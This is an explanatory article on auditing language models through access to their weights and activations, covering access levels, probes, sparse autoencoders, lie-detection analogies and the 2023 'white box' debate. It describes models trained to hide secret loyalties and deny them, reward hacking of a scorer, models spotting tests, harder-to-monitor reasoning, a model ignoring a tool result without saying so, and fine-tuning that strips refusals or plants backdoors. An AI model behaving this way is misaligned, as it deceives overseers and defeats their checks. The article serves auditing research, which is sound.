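# Auditing AI systems through direct access to their internals, and the dual-use risks of that access

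## What does it mean to have direct access to a model's internals?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what text comes next. Most of what distinguishes one model from another is stored in a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run, copy, study and alter the model. An auditor with direct access examines the numbers that produce the model's answers, and sometimes changes them, in addition to asking questions and reading the answers. Developers can do this with their own models, and anyone can do it with a model whose file is free to download. The same access also allows misuse, such as undoing the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

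### One sentence on its way through a model

Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works* describes a language model as "a very sophisticated next-token predictor". Tokens are words or pieces of words. If the text is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the next token should be "Austin". The model first splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer combines the lists with one another, multiplies them by stored numbers and adds the result back to them. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

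The stored numbers are the weights. Training fixes them, and they are the same whether the prompt concerns Dallas or pancakes. There are a lot of them: Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, put the memory needed to run a model with 530 billion weights at a terabyte. The activations are the lists as they change on the way up the stack, and every prompt produces different ones. In symbols, if $h_\ell$ stands for the activations that enter layer $\ell$ and $W_\ell$ for that layer's weights, then

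$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell;\, W_\ell)$$

where $f_\ell$ is the layer's fixed recipe for combining and multiplying.

A model's activations can represent intermediate steps that don't appear in its output. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced how one of those models processed the Dallas sentence. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, activations representing "Texas" appeared first, and the model used them to reach "Austin", although the word "Texas" is in neither the question nor the answer.

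Training needs some way to work out which weights were responsible for a bad guess. Say the model puts probability $p$ on "Austin". The loss, a score for how badly the guess missed, is $L = -\ln p$, which comes to about 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9. For each weight $w$ one can calculate how the loss would move if $w$ moved slightly. That collection of slopes, one per weight, is the gradient, and a training step nudges every weight downhill:

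$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. Gradients do not sit in the file. Someone has to compute them afresh for a particular input and a particular target. Auditors want them for a reason of their own: the same calculation, run on the input instead of the weights, points to the changes in a prompt that would push the model towards a failure. (With text this takes some approximation, since nobody can change a word by a hundredth.)

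Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on new examples. A modest amount of data can change the model's habits considerably. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of models with planted habits, such as flattery, built for testing auditing tools. One of its two methods for planting a habit was to fine-tune Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which has about 70 billion weights, on 6,000 conversations. Half of these showed the habit and half were ordinary chat.

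### Levels of access

Software testers have long classified tests by how much of a system the tester can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies this scheme to AI and adds two categories, de facto white-box and outside-the-box access.

| Level | What the auditor can reach | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Run sets of test questions; search by hand or by program for prompts that produce failures |
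| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities or certain activations | All of the above, with probabilities to guide the search |
| De facto white-box | All internals, but only indirectly, with no way to copy the weights | Use gradients to search for failures; interfere with activations; study mechanisms; fine-tune |
| White-box | All internals, without restriction | All of the above, and copy the weights |
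| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documents, the developer's own test results | Check data and methods; trace a flaw to its origin; aim new tests at what the developer left untested |

The first four rows are ordered by level of access. Outside-the-box access is separate, because a person could have the entire training set and no way to send the model a prompt. Grey-box access covers a range, and Casper and colleagues treat de facto white-box access as the form closest to full white-box access. With this form, the auditor sends instructions to the developer's servers, which run them on the real model and return only the results. In principle, the auditor can do everything that white-box access allows except take a copy of the model.

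A person's level of access to a model depends mostly on where they work. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers often have only black-box access to deployed systems, while teams inside a company may also see the internals and the training process.

Researchers use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access and reserve "white-box" for those who can also change the loss that the fine-tuning minimises. Casper and colleagues treat all fine-tuning as more than grey-box access. The definitions in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) differ even more. Its white-box investigator has the training data as well as the weights, and its grey-box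 investigator has a deployed system's logs and instructions but cannot see the model's internals. Readers therefore learn little from being told that an audit was "grey-box" unless they also know which operations the auditors could perform.

### Reading and writing

A different distinction cuts across the levels. Read access is permission to inspect internals, and write access is permission to change them.

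When a model runs on its developer's server, the developer can easily grant read access without write access, or write access without read access. An interface that reports the probability of each output token gives users a small amount of read access and no write access. With OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, which Casper and colleagues cite, customers could have a model's weights adjusted to fit their own examples without seeing the weights.

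Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built a research service that lets researchers read and change a model's internals over a network. A researcher writes an experiment, and the service runs it on a shared copy of a large model. In their terms, a "getter" carries a value from the model's computation into the experiment, and a "setter" carries a value from the experiment back into the computation. In their example, the small model Llama 3.1 8B would normally continue the prompt "The truth is the" with "truth". When the researcher sets three neurons (individual numbers among the activations) in one layer to 10, the continuation becomes "lie".

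An edit of that kind changes only the activations, so it lasts for one run and leaves the file as it was, whereas a change to the weights persists in that copy until somebody reverses it. In the Dallas experiment, the researchers also replaced "Texas" with "California" partway through the computation, and the model produced "Sacramento". That result is much stronger evidence that the Texas activations affected the answer than their presence alone.

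Anyone who holds a full copy of a model's weights can both read and change them. Access can be limited to reading only while the model runs on someone else's computer, which can block some requests. Running a model requires loading its weights into memory, and the computer's owner can print or overwrite anything in memory. Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) explains this by the double nature of software, since a model is both a tool that people can use and information that they can inspect, copy and share. A cloud service can let people use the model without giving them a copy to modify. Once others have the weights, the developer cannot take them back and has little say over who receives them next.

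This is ordinarily the case with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and it would also be the case if a model's weights were stolen. A developer can try to build weights that resist alteration, but it can't stop whoever holds them from trying to alter them.

### Four operations

Most of what auditors do with internals comes down to measuring, ablating, versioning and comparing.

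Measuring means recording internal values while a model runs, for example to see whether activations for "Texas" appear between "Dallas" and "Austin". The usual tools are probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can often name. Ablating means removing a component or a direction from the computation to see what changes, such as whether the model still arrives at Austin without the Texas activations. Versioning means keeping and identifying exact states of the weights, so that a developer can put the Dallas question to both a checkpoint saved halfway through training and the finished model, and know which is which. Comparing means looking for differences between two related models. If someone fine-tunes a model on recipes, the difference between the old and new weights should relate to cooking. *Watch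 the Weights* (2025) proposes a method that analyses such weight differences directly, without needing the fine-tuning data.

Measuring requires only read access. Ablating requires write access, if only for one run, so an auditor with read-only access cannot do it. Versioning and comparing require more than one state of the model, plus some assurance that the file under examination is the one the public uses. Evaluators can work with several states without access to internals. Charnock and colleagues list checkpoints from various points in training among the things a developer can offer to evaluators who have only black-box access.

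### What an audit tries to establish

An AI audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has undesired behaviours, aims or capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, to mean independent checks on everything a leading developer claims about safety and security, including how the company protects its data and makes its decisions. Sheshadri and colleagues use the narrower term "alignment auditing" to mean investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. Access to internals matters most for this narrower task.

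Undesired behaviours and aims are usually dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way across situations, including ones that have not yet arisen. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. A model may favour one country's interests only when a conversation touches on them, and show no sign of this in a thousand other answers. Some of the AuditBench models have this sort of secret loyalty and do not admit to it when asked. An auditor wants to know how a model would behave in situations that the test questions don't cover.

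Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views, as an example of where access to internals might help. An auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the replies, but only for as many pairs of conversations as time allows. Alternatively, the auditor can test whether any classifier can identify the user's professed politics from the model's activations. If none can, the model seems to lack the information it would need to pander, and that would also hold for conversations nobody has tried.

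The argument is good, but it can only count against pandering. Finding the user's politics in the activations would not show that the model panders, since the information might not affect the reply. And a classifier that finds nothing may just be a poor classifier.

Having every number in a model is far from having an explanation of how it works. A model's strategies come from training rather than being written by hand, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) concedes that they "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a practical standard, under which understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. An auditor studying a model's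 dispositions needs more or less that ability to predict behaviour on arbitrary inputs. Only experiments can settle whether current methods come close to providing it, or at least get further than careful questioning does.

Direct access to a model's internals also lets people modify the model. Shevlane observed that AI is dual-use on two levels, because people can use an existing model for good or bad purposes, and can also modify a model that its makers designed only for good ones. Auditors fine-tune a model to find out what it can do, and ablate features to test explanations of how it works. Someone else with the same access can use the same methods to remove a safeguard, or to plant a behavior that the model's next user will not notice.

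## What can be examined in a model that cannot be examined in a person?

Employers, courts and security services judge people's dispositions almost entirely from the outside. They ask questions, check references, watch how someone behaves and sometimes attach sensors. Neuroscientists can look inside the brain, but only at a small share of its cells at a time. An auditor with a model's weights can inspect every number in the model and repeat any test as often as the budget allows. This access helps a great deal with some questions, but less with predicting how the model will behave in the future under different instructions.

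### Olah's six advantages

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who reverse-engineers neural networks, gives six reasons why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. The most basic is that researchers can routinely record the response of every neuron in an artificial network to millions of inputs. A neuroscientist can record from only a limited number of neurons, has limited control over which ones, and can present only so many stimuli. Recordings from an artificial network also contain no noise, and its neurons don't tire. Researchers who forgot to record something can return to the same neurons, which will not have changed.

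A model's weights are the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons, so an auditor with access to the weights can also read those strengths directly. Neuroscientists have put great effort into mapping the connectome, the graph of which neurons connect to which, but even a complete map would not give the strength of each connection or show whether it excites or inhibits. Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, of which implanted electrodes reach a tiny fraction.

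Olah also points out that shared weights reduce the number of neurons people have to study. Designers of image networks often make many neurons share one set of weights, so that the same edge detector, for example, operates at every spot in the picture. Anyone who understands one of these neurons understands all its duplicates. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, whereas Olah counts only about 1,000 distinct ones in the early visual layers of the image network InceptionV1, few enough for people to study one at a time. Language models share weights too, since each layer applies the same weights to every token, but they are so much larger that they still have far more neurons than people could easily study one at a time. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with 28,672 neurons each in their main processing step, or about 2.3 million in total.

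A neuron in a model that responds to photographs of dogs may be detecting a dog's head, an ear, or a background feature common in dog photographs. Researchers can find out by starting with random noise and gradually adjusting the image so that the neuron responds more strongly. What appears in the final image is there because it raised the response, though the constraints researchers put on the image also affect the result, as Olah acknowledges. Neuroscientists have tried something similar by optimising images for an artificial network that imitates a biological neuron, but some of what appears in those images may excite only the imitation.

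Researchers can also switch chosen neurons in an artificial network on or off with a line or two of code. Optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, was a major advance for neuroscience because it let researchers do this temporarily to biological neurons. Olah cites work that removed trees and windows from generated images by ablating neurons, and other work that made a game-playing agent blind to one kind of enemy without harming its other skills.

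The last advantage on the list is that researchers can all study the same network. No two animals have the same neurons, so when one laboratory reports an interesting cell, no other laboratory can study it, and the first soon loses it as well. Everyone who works on InceptionV1 can examine the same neurons, so findings accumulate in a way that findings about individual animal cells can't. Olah and his collaborators all know that neuron 4c:447 detects cars, and Olah could recognise by eye which neurons a colleague elsewhere had used in a picture posted online.

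Brains may be easier to study than models in some ways, though almost any neuroscientist would still prefer the access that researchers have to models. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* points out that widespread or long-running computation in a brain uses energy, which favours keeping each computation in one place, and that brain regions specialise fairly consistently. A neuroscientist therefore has a rough idea of what a region does before studying it.

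### Copies, resets and replays

Because a model is a file, an auditor can also copy it, return it to an earlier state, and run the same episode again.

An auditor who suspects that a model gives worse loan advice to people of one nationality can send the same request to two fresh copies of the model, changing only the word for the nationality. Any difference in the probabilities that the two copies compute comes from that word. Researchers who study discrimination by human employers use a similar method with pairs of invented job applications. They can't easily send both applications to the same manager, who might notice, so they send them to many managers and compare averages, which shows how employers behave as a group but reveals little about any one of them.

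An auditor can ask a model a thousand questions and reset it before each one, so that earlier questions don't affect its answers. This can't be done in an interview, because a person has heard the earlier questions and may have worked out from them what the interviewer is after.

When a model has behaved strangely, an auditor with the right records can rerun the conversation and inspect the computation at any layer, which is impossible with a person. The obstacles are minor engineering problems. The records must include the full input, the random draws that selected each token, and the version of the weights, which developers can identify with snapshots and hashes (short fingerprints of a file). Even then, replays can differ slightly, because parallel processors don't always add numbers in the same order and the rounding errors vary.

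This freedom to experiment assumes that networks are not moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. Olah, who cares deeply about animal welfare, counts it as a bonus that he never has to decide whether an experiment's benefit justifies the suffering it causes, or deal with the boards that review research on human subjects. He adds that people should think critically about whether networks might at some point count as moral patients. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suspects that the question of whether AI systems deserve rights will become important. If models did turn out to be moral patients, copying one a thousand times, damaging each copy differently and deleting them all would need at least the kind of justification that animal experiments need now.

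### Assessing a person's dispositions

Psychologists usually measure personality with inventories, which are long questionnaires about a person's habits and preferences. They judge an inventory partly by its stability on retest: the same people fill it in twice, some weeks apart, and the psychologist correlates the two sets of scores. If the correlation is $r$ and the scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, then the typical error in one person's score is

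$$\text{SEM} = \sigma\sqrt{1-r}$$

With $\sigma = 10$ and $r = 0.84$, the error is 4 points, so someone who scores 60 in March could easily score 56 in April without having changed. Scores taken years apart correlate less, partly because people change.

A model that takes the questionnaire twice with the same input and the same random draws will give the same answers both times. The test-retest correlation $r$ is then 1, but only because the second test repeats the same computation. To learn anything about stability, the auditor would have to vary the wording, the instructions or the preceding conversation and check whether the scores change.

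The larger weakness of inventories is that people can fake their answers. Job applicants can usually tell which answers an employer would prefer, and test designers add questions to catch people who claim implausible virtue. Auditors have the same problem when they ask a model about itself, as with the secretly loyal models in AuditBench.

The polygraph was supposed to get around faking by measuring reactions that people don't choose, such as changes in heart rate. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of the US National Research Council, explains that the readings are affected by an honest person's fear of not being believed as well as a liar's fear of being caught. When the question concerned a specific incident and the examinees had no training in beating the test, polygraphs distinguished lies from truth well above chance, though far from perfectly. The committee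 thought accuracy was almost certainly lower in employee screening, where the questions are vague. For example, an honest employee may not know how to answer "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" Iacono and Ben-Shakhar's *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) revisits that report. By then, supporters of the main polygraph method were claiming an accuracy of 90% or better, although the original report had concluded that its error rate was unknown.

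Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in the brain, a coarse indicator of how active the neurons in a region are. In *Lying in the Scanner*, Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2011) used it to detect whether individual participants were concealing information. They got every case right, but accuracy fell to 33% after they trained participants in countermeasures.

Even without countermeasures, a scanner that separates liars from truth-tellers may be detecting something other than lying. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) tested this on 33 people in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*. Each participant saw two ways of splitting money with a stranger, for example $10 and $7 or $7 and $10, and sent the stranger a message about which to choose. In the deception task, the message was a factual claim that could be false, such as "Option A will earn you more money than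 B". In the control task, the message only stated a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A", so participants could be just as selfish but could not lie.

Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on brain scans from the deception task and tested it on people it had not seen. Given one averaged scan of a person lying and one of the same person telling the truth, it correctly identified which was which 78.8% of the time. On the control task, where nobody lied, the same classifier identified the selfish choices 69.7% of the time, which was not significantly different statistically. It did no better than chance at separating lies from choices that were merely selfish. Much of what it detected was therefore selfishness, or something close to it.

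A probe can fail in the same way. A classifier trained on a model's activations during honest and dishonest answers may pick up whatever tends to accompany dishonesty in the training examples, such as a sensitive topic or a user who would dislike the truth. An auditor can test for this more easily than a researcher studying people can, because a model can do thousands of control tasks overnight. Lee and colleagues also offer a partial fix that should carry over to models, which is to train the classifier to succeed on the deception task while performing at chance on the control task. In their data, some brain regions still predicted deception after this training, but the primary visual cortex no longer did.

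Another problem with laboratory studies of lying is that the experimenter usually tells the volunteers to lie. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* notes that such volunteers lack the motives and stakes of someone who lies for gain. AI researchers face a similar problem when they test their methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. A flaw installed with a few thousand examples might look different inside the model from one that arose by accident over months of training. Researchers can't check this without some examples of accidental flaws.

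Courts have been wary of brain scans. *fMRI and Lie Detection* describes two American cases from 2012, a fraud case and a murder trial, in which judges excluded brain-scan evidence. *Lie Detection* reviews the whole range of methods and puts their success rates well below the standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt".

An auditor can remove one component of a model (ablation), run ten thousand conversations with and without it, and then restore it. The human counterpart is the lesion study. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of Phineas Gage's head, and his doctor later reported that a capable and well-liked railway foreman had become fitful and profane. Neurologists have learned a great deal from patients like Gage, but the method is severely limited. Researchers cannot choose where an accident or stroke causes damage, and the damage is rarely confined to one brain region.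 They seldom have good measurements from before the injury, and they cannot put the tissue back to see whether the old behaviour returns.

### Ten spies among ten thousand

In its best-known argument, which does not depend on physiology, the National Research Council committee imagined an agency giving polygraph tests to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar has a 90% chance of getting a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truth-teller. An index of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The assumption was generous, since the median the committee found in laboratory data was 0.86.

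The agency has to choose a threshold. If it sets the test to catch 80% of spies, 8 spies fail and so do 1,598 loyal employees. Write $\pi$ for the share of spies among the employees, $s$ for the share of spies who fail the test and $f$ for the share of loyal employees who fail it. Then the probability that someone who fails is a spy is

$$P(\text{spy}\mid\text{fail}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f} = \frac{0.001\times 0.8}{0.001\times 0.8 + 0.999\times 0.16} \approx 0.005$$

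or about 1 in 200. With a stricter threshold only 41 people fail, but just 2 of them are spies, and the other 8 spies go back to work with a pass. At this setting the test classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, which sounds excellent until one notices that a rubber stamp reading "loyal" would be right about 99.9% of them.

The same calculation applies to AI models. If the 10,000 were models on a public download site, and 10 of them had a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger), a detector as accurate as the polygraph would also flag 1,606 suspects. A probe that monitors a model's activations for deception could be much more accurate and still flag mostly honest conversations. In an invented example, the probe monitors a million conversations, of which 100 are deceptive, and it catches 95% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags only 1% of the honest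 ones. It would flag 95 deceptive conversations and 9,999 honest ones.

| Test | Targets | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph, sensitive setting (National Research Council) | 10 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, strict setting (National Research Council) | 10 in 10,000 | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |
| Invented probe on a model's conversations | 100 in 1,000,000 | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

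The committee pointed out that doctors can follow an imperfect screening test with a better one, but that the polygraph had no such follow-up. An auditor may have one, such as a second probe. If the second probe had the same error rates and examined the 10,094 flagged conversations, it would leave about 90 deceptive ones and 100 honest ones, so nearly half the remaining flags would be correct. This works only if the two probes make their mistakes independently. Running the first probe again on the same activations would just produce the same results, and two probes trained on the same examples may well share a confound, as the scans in the money game did.

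This framework is harder to apply to an audit of a single important model, because there is no population from which to take $\pi$. The auditor has to judge how likely a hidden aim was before the test. With the hypothetical probe's error rates, an alarm implies a 99% chance of a hidden aim if the auditor's initial estimate was 50%, but only about 9% if it was 1 in 1,000. Test collections don't help the auditor choose that estimate. If every model in a collection has a planted flaw, any alarm will be correct that a flaw is present, even if the detector is poor.

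### The argument over "white box"

In 2023 several people who work on AI safety argued about how useful access to a model's internals is, largely by debating the phrase "white box". Belrose, who led interpretability research at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, started the argument. She wrote that human and animal brains are black boxes, so parents have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments, which often misfire. She called AI systems white boxes because people have "full read-write access to their internals" and can analyse and manipulate them "however we want at essentially no cost".

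Belrose's main example was gradient descent, which trains a model through small adjustments that reduce its error. She argued that this procedure is almost impossible to trick, because everything the model computes goes into calculating the gradient. If a model were secretly planning murder, she argued, the planning would not help it earn good ratings from people, and training would almost surely make such planning less likely. Later that year, Quintin Pope and Belrose made the white-box claim a main argument in their essay *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

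One critic replied that a trained model resembles a computer program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. The critic suggested that most software engineers would call a terabyte of compiled code closer to a black box than a white box, although they could inspect every bit of it. Enthusiasts can't easily dismiss the comparison, because Olah makes a similar one in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, where he likens a network's parameters to a compiled binary program and his own field to reverse engineering.

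Belrose answered that running a gradient-based optimiser on a network takes very few resources and is enough for good-enough alignment, so interpretability is a bonus. On this view, developers can fine-tune a trillion weights to do what they want, which they can't do with a terabyte of compiled code. The critic replied that being able to adjust something is different from being able to see how it works. A box with knobs on the outside is still a black box, while an old thermostat with a broken dial is easy to understand even though no one can adjust it.

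The same misunderstanding came up when Nate Soares, in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), objected that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them. He thought that having them was a reason for hope, but that the slow pace of interpretability research undermined it. Pope replied in the comments that the white-box claim had almost nothing to do with interpretability. He meant that optimisation that uses a system's internals controls the system better than optimisation that doesn't, even when the person running it has no idea how the system works.

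In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes (2023) proposed two facts that everyone should be able to accept. The first is that people can view any or all of a model's weights and activations and perform gradient descent on the weights, which nobody could do even with a mouse's brain. The second is that if a model reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt, a satisfying explanation of why it didn't output "banana" might take decades of work. Aircraft designers, by contrast, could probably explain fairly quickly why their plane pitches to the left in thin air. Byrnes did not think that either fact should settle how worried anyone is about AI.

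"Decades" now looks too pessimistic for at least some answers, because Anthropic's researchers have traced how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin". But the two facts still describe an auditor's position quite well. Pope and Belrose's claim was about write access, and mostly about developers, who want to change what a model does. An auditor mostly wants to know what a model will do, so the critics' complaint matters more for auditing.

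A commenter on Belrose's essay identified a gap in the argument about gradient descent. A model that behaves well everywhere and one that has learned to behave well only in situations like those in training would earn the same ratings in training, so the ratings don't steer gradient descent towards the first. Belrose would presumably reply that gradient descent favours simple solutions and that a hidden plot is an extra complication. That may often be true, but an auditor can't assume it was true of the particular model being examined. The commenter doubted that the interpretability methods of 2023 could reliably tell the two models apart.

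### What the weights leave out

Weights are only part of what determines how a model behaves. Write $c$ for everything the model has in front of it: the developer's instructions, the persona it has been given, the conversation so far, any stored notes about the user, and whatever its tools have returned. The weights $W$ fix the probability of each response given $c$. A disposition towards some behaviour $b$ is then something like

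$$d_b(W, D) = \Pr_{c\sim D}\left[\,b \mid c, W\,\right]$$

that is, how often $b$ occurs over a range $D$ of situations. An auditor with perfect white-box access has $W$. The auditor does not have $D$, because it depends on what customers will do with the model.

An auditor cannot test a model in every situation. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{100}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and most real conversations are far longer. The auditor must therefore either generalise from a sample, as a psychologist does, or find a mechanism inside the model that explains its behaviour across many situations. The second option is the main promise of access to internals, and nothing comparable is available for people. But to find a mechanism by recording activations, the auditor must first run the model on an input that triggers it.

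Personas make this harder. Another commenter on Belrose's essay raised the possibility that a model represents a goal only while it is playing a certain character. An auditor who recorded the activations of the default assistant would find no sign of such a goal, even if the recording was accurate. Tools have a similar effect. A model that can only chat cannot delete a customer's files, so its carelessness with files may become apparent only when somebody connects it to a computer.

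A model may also pick up clues that it is being tested and change its behavior. People in scanners also respond to cues, and *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* warns that a questioner's tone and manner can affect the measured brain activity. A text-only model can't hear tone of voice, but an implausible scenario can reveal that it is being tested. Soares expected that an AI system would have many ways to distinguish a simulated opportunity from a real one. Resetting the model removes its memory of earlier tests but not the clues in the test itself.

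Exact repetition also has a limit. Pope and Belrose had argued that because experimenters can reset an AI system's memories, their experiments are perfectly reproducible and the system can't adapt to them. Byrnes granted this for the language models of the time, whose weights stay fixed during use. But he expected future systems to keep learning in use, as people do. Even reading the morning newspaper would then change a system's weights from those tested, leaving the experimenters' results at least open to question. Belrose replied that experimenters could study this learning too, by letting the system learn for a while in different environments and observing what happens.

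That would help, and another participant in the discussion sensibly pointed out that most of what you know about an adult is still true after they read a newspaper. Byrnes was thinking of longer periods, because he thought the useful comparison was with how a person's values change over years. An assistant that keeps notes between conversations already raises a milder version of the problem. Its weights don't change, but an auditor who tested it without any notes has not tested the assistant that a customer has been using for months. Somebody would have to save the notes along with the weights.

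Some kinds of evidence are available for people but not for models. An employer choosing a treasurer can look at twenty years of conduct by the same person, some of it under real temptation. A popular model has had far more conversations than any treasurer, but they belong to one version, and the next version has different weights and no record. Even with people, inferences from a record can be wrong. The National Research Council questioned whether past drug use, or lying about it, predicts future spying.

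The treasurer also risks losing a career and going to prison, which gives other people a reason to expect good conduct even if they can't know the treasurer's mind. The National Research Council found that even an inaccurate polygraph may be useful in a similar way, because people who believe in it are more likely to confess and less likely to apply for the job. No one has shown that a model would respond to the prospect of an audit in the same way, and the penalties for a failure fall on the company that built or deployed it. Those penalties give the company good reason to want audits that work, but they aren't evidence of how its model is disposed to behave.

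## How do auditors read what a model is representing?

Auditors read a model by translating its activations into something a person can understand. In a large model, each layer's activations consist of several thousand numbers per token. The four main tools for translating them are linear probes, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders.

A real case helps to compare them. While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.6, early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian to a person who had written entirely in English. The replies alone didn't show why, so an auditor would want to know what the activations represented about that person before the first Russian word appeared.

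Auditors can sometimes get this sort of explanation from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but this source is becoming less dependable. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

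### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for one property that the auditor has chosen beforehand. To build one for native speakers of Russian, the auditor might collect 1,000 conversations with Russian speakers and 1,000 with other people, run the model on all of them, and record the activations $h$ at a chosen layer and token. A standard fitting procedure then finds a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ for which

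$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

comes out close to 1 for the Russian speakers and close to 0 for everyone else. The product $w\cdot h$ is a weighted sum of the activations, and the fraction squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For a new conversation the probe outputs one number, an estimate of how likely it is that the user's first language is Russian.

A probe's weighted sum takes far less computation than the model itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) suggests that probes might need little enough computation to run throughout a model's training, unlike more computationally demanding tools. A weighted sum also has little capacity to produce made-up content.

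It can still pick up a confound, as the brain scans in the money game did. If many of the Russian speakers in the examples mention Moscow, the auditor may end up with a detector for mentions of Moscow rather than for Russian speakers.

A probe can also miss a property that is present. Suppose two of the activations, $x$ and $y$, are always either 1 or −1, and the user is a Russian speaker exactly when they are equal. A linear probe would have to make $w_1x+w_2y+b$ positive at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and adding those two conditions gives $2b>0$. It would also have to make the sum negative at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, which gives $2b<0$. No linear probe can do both, although anyone could tell whether the user speaks Russian by comparing the two numbers. Casper and colleagues' test for pandering is whether any classifier can find the user's politics, so an auditor who has tried only linear probes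 hasn't completed it.

A more basic limitation is that somebody has to think of the property first. An auditor with no theory about the Russian replies wouldn't know what examples to collect.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs neither labelled examples nor a theory. It is a small network that researchers train to copy activations by way of a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero:

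$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

Here $f$ is the long list, whose entries are the features, and $\hat h$ is the copy. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises active features, so the network learns to rebuild each activation from a few reusable features. To name a feature, a person or another model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and works out what they have in common. The auditor then gets a short list of features for each token, such as "Russian language, strong; alcohol, weak".

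Anthropic's researchers used features of this kind to explain why Claude Opus 4.6 gave an answer that contradicted its tool's output. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the investigators had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced which features had contributed to the answer, and found that features for numbers ending in 91 had been active while the model was still reading the question. These outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. The model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and then relied mostly on its own result.

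The autoencoder's copies lose information, sometimes a lot of it. According to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024), when researchers replaced one layer's activations with these copies, the model's predictions usually became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This describes the autoencoders of 2024, but lost information is a general problem for auditors, because nobody knows in advance whether it includes what they are looking for.

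An autoencoder can also lack a feature for a particular concept. Researchers trained one of Anthropic's test models to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. The model's autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the scoring system, which was what an auditor needed to know about.

### The case for reading neurons directly

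Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely because the network's own units, its neurons, had seemed unreadable. A neuron in a language model computes a single number from the activations, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result back:

$$h \leftarrow h + \sum_i a_i(h)\, d_i$$

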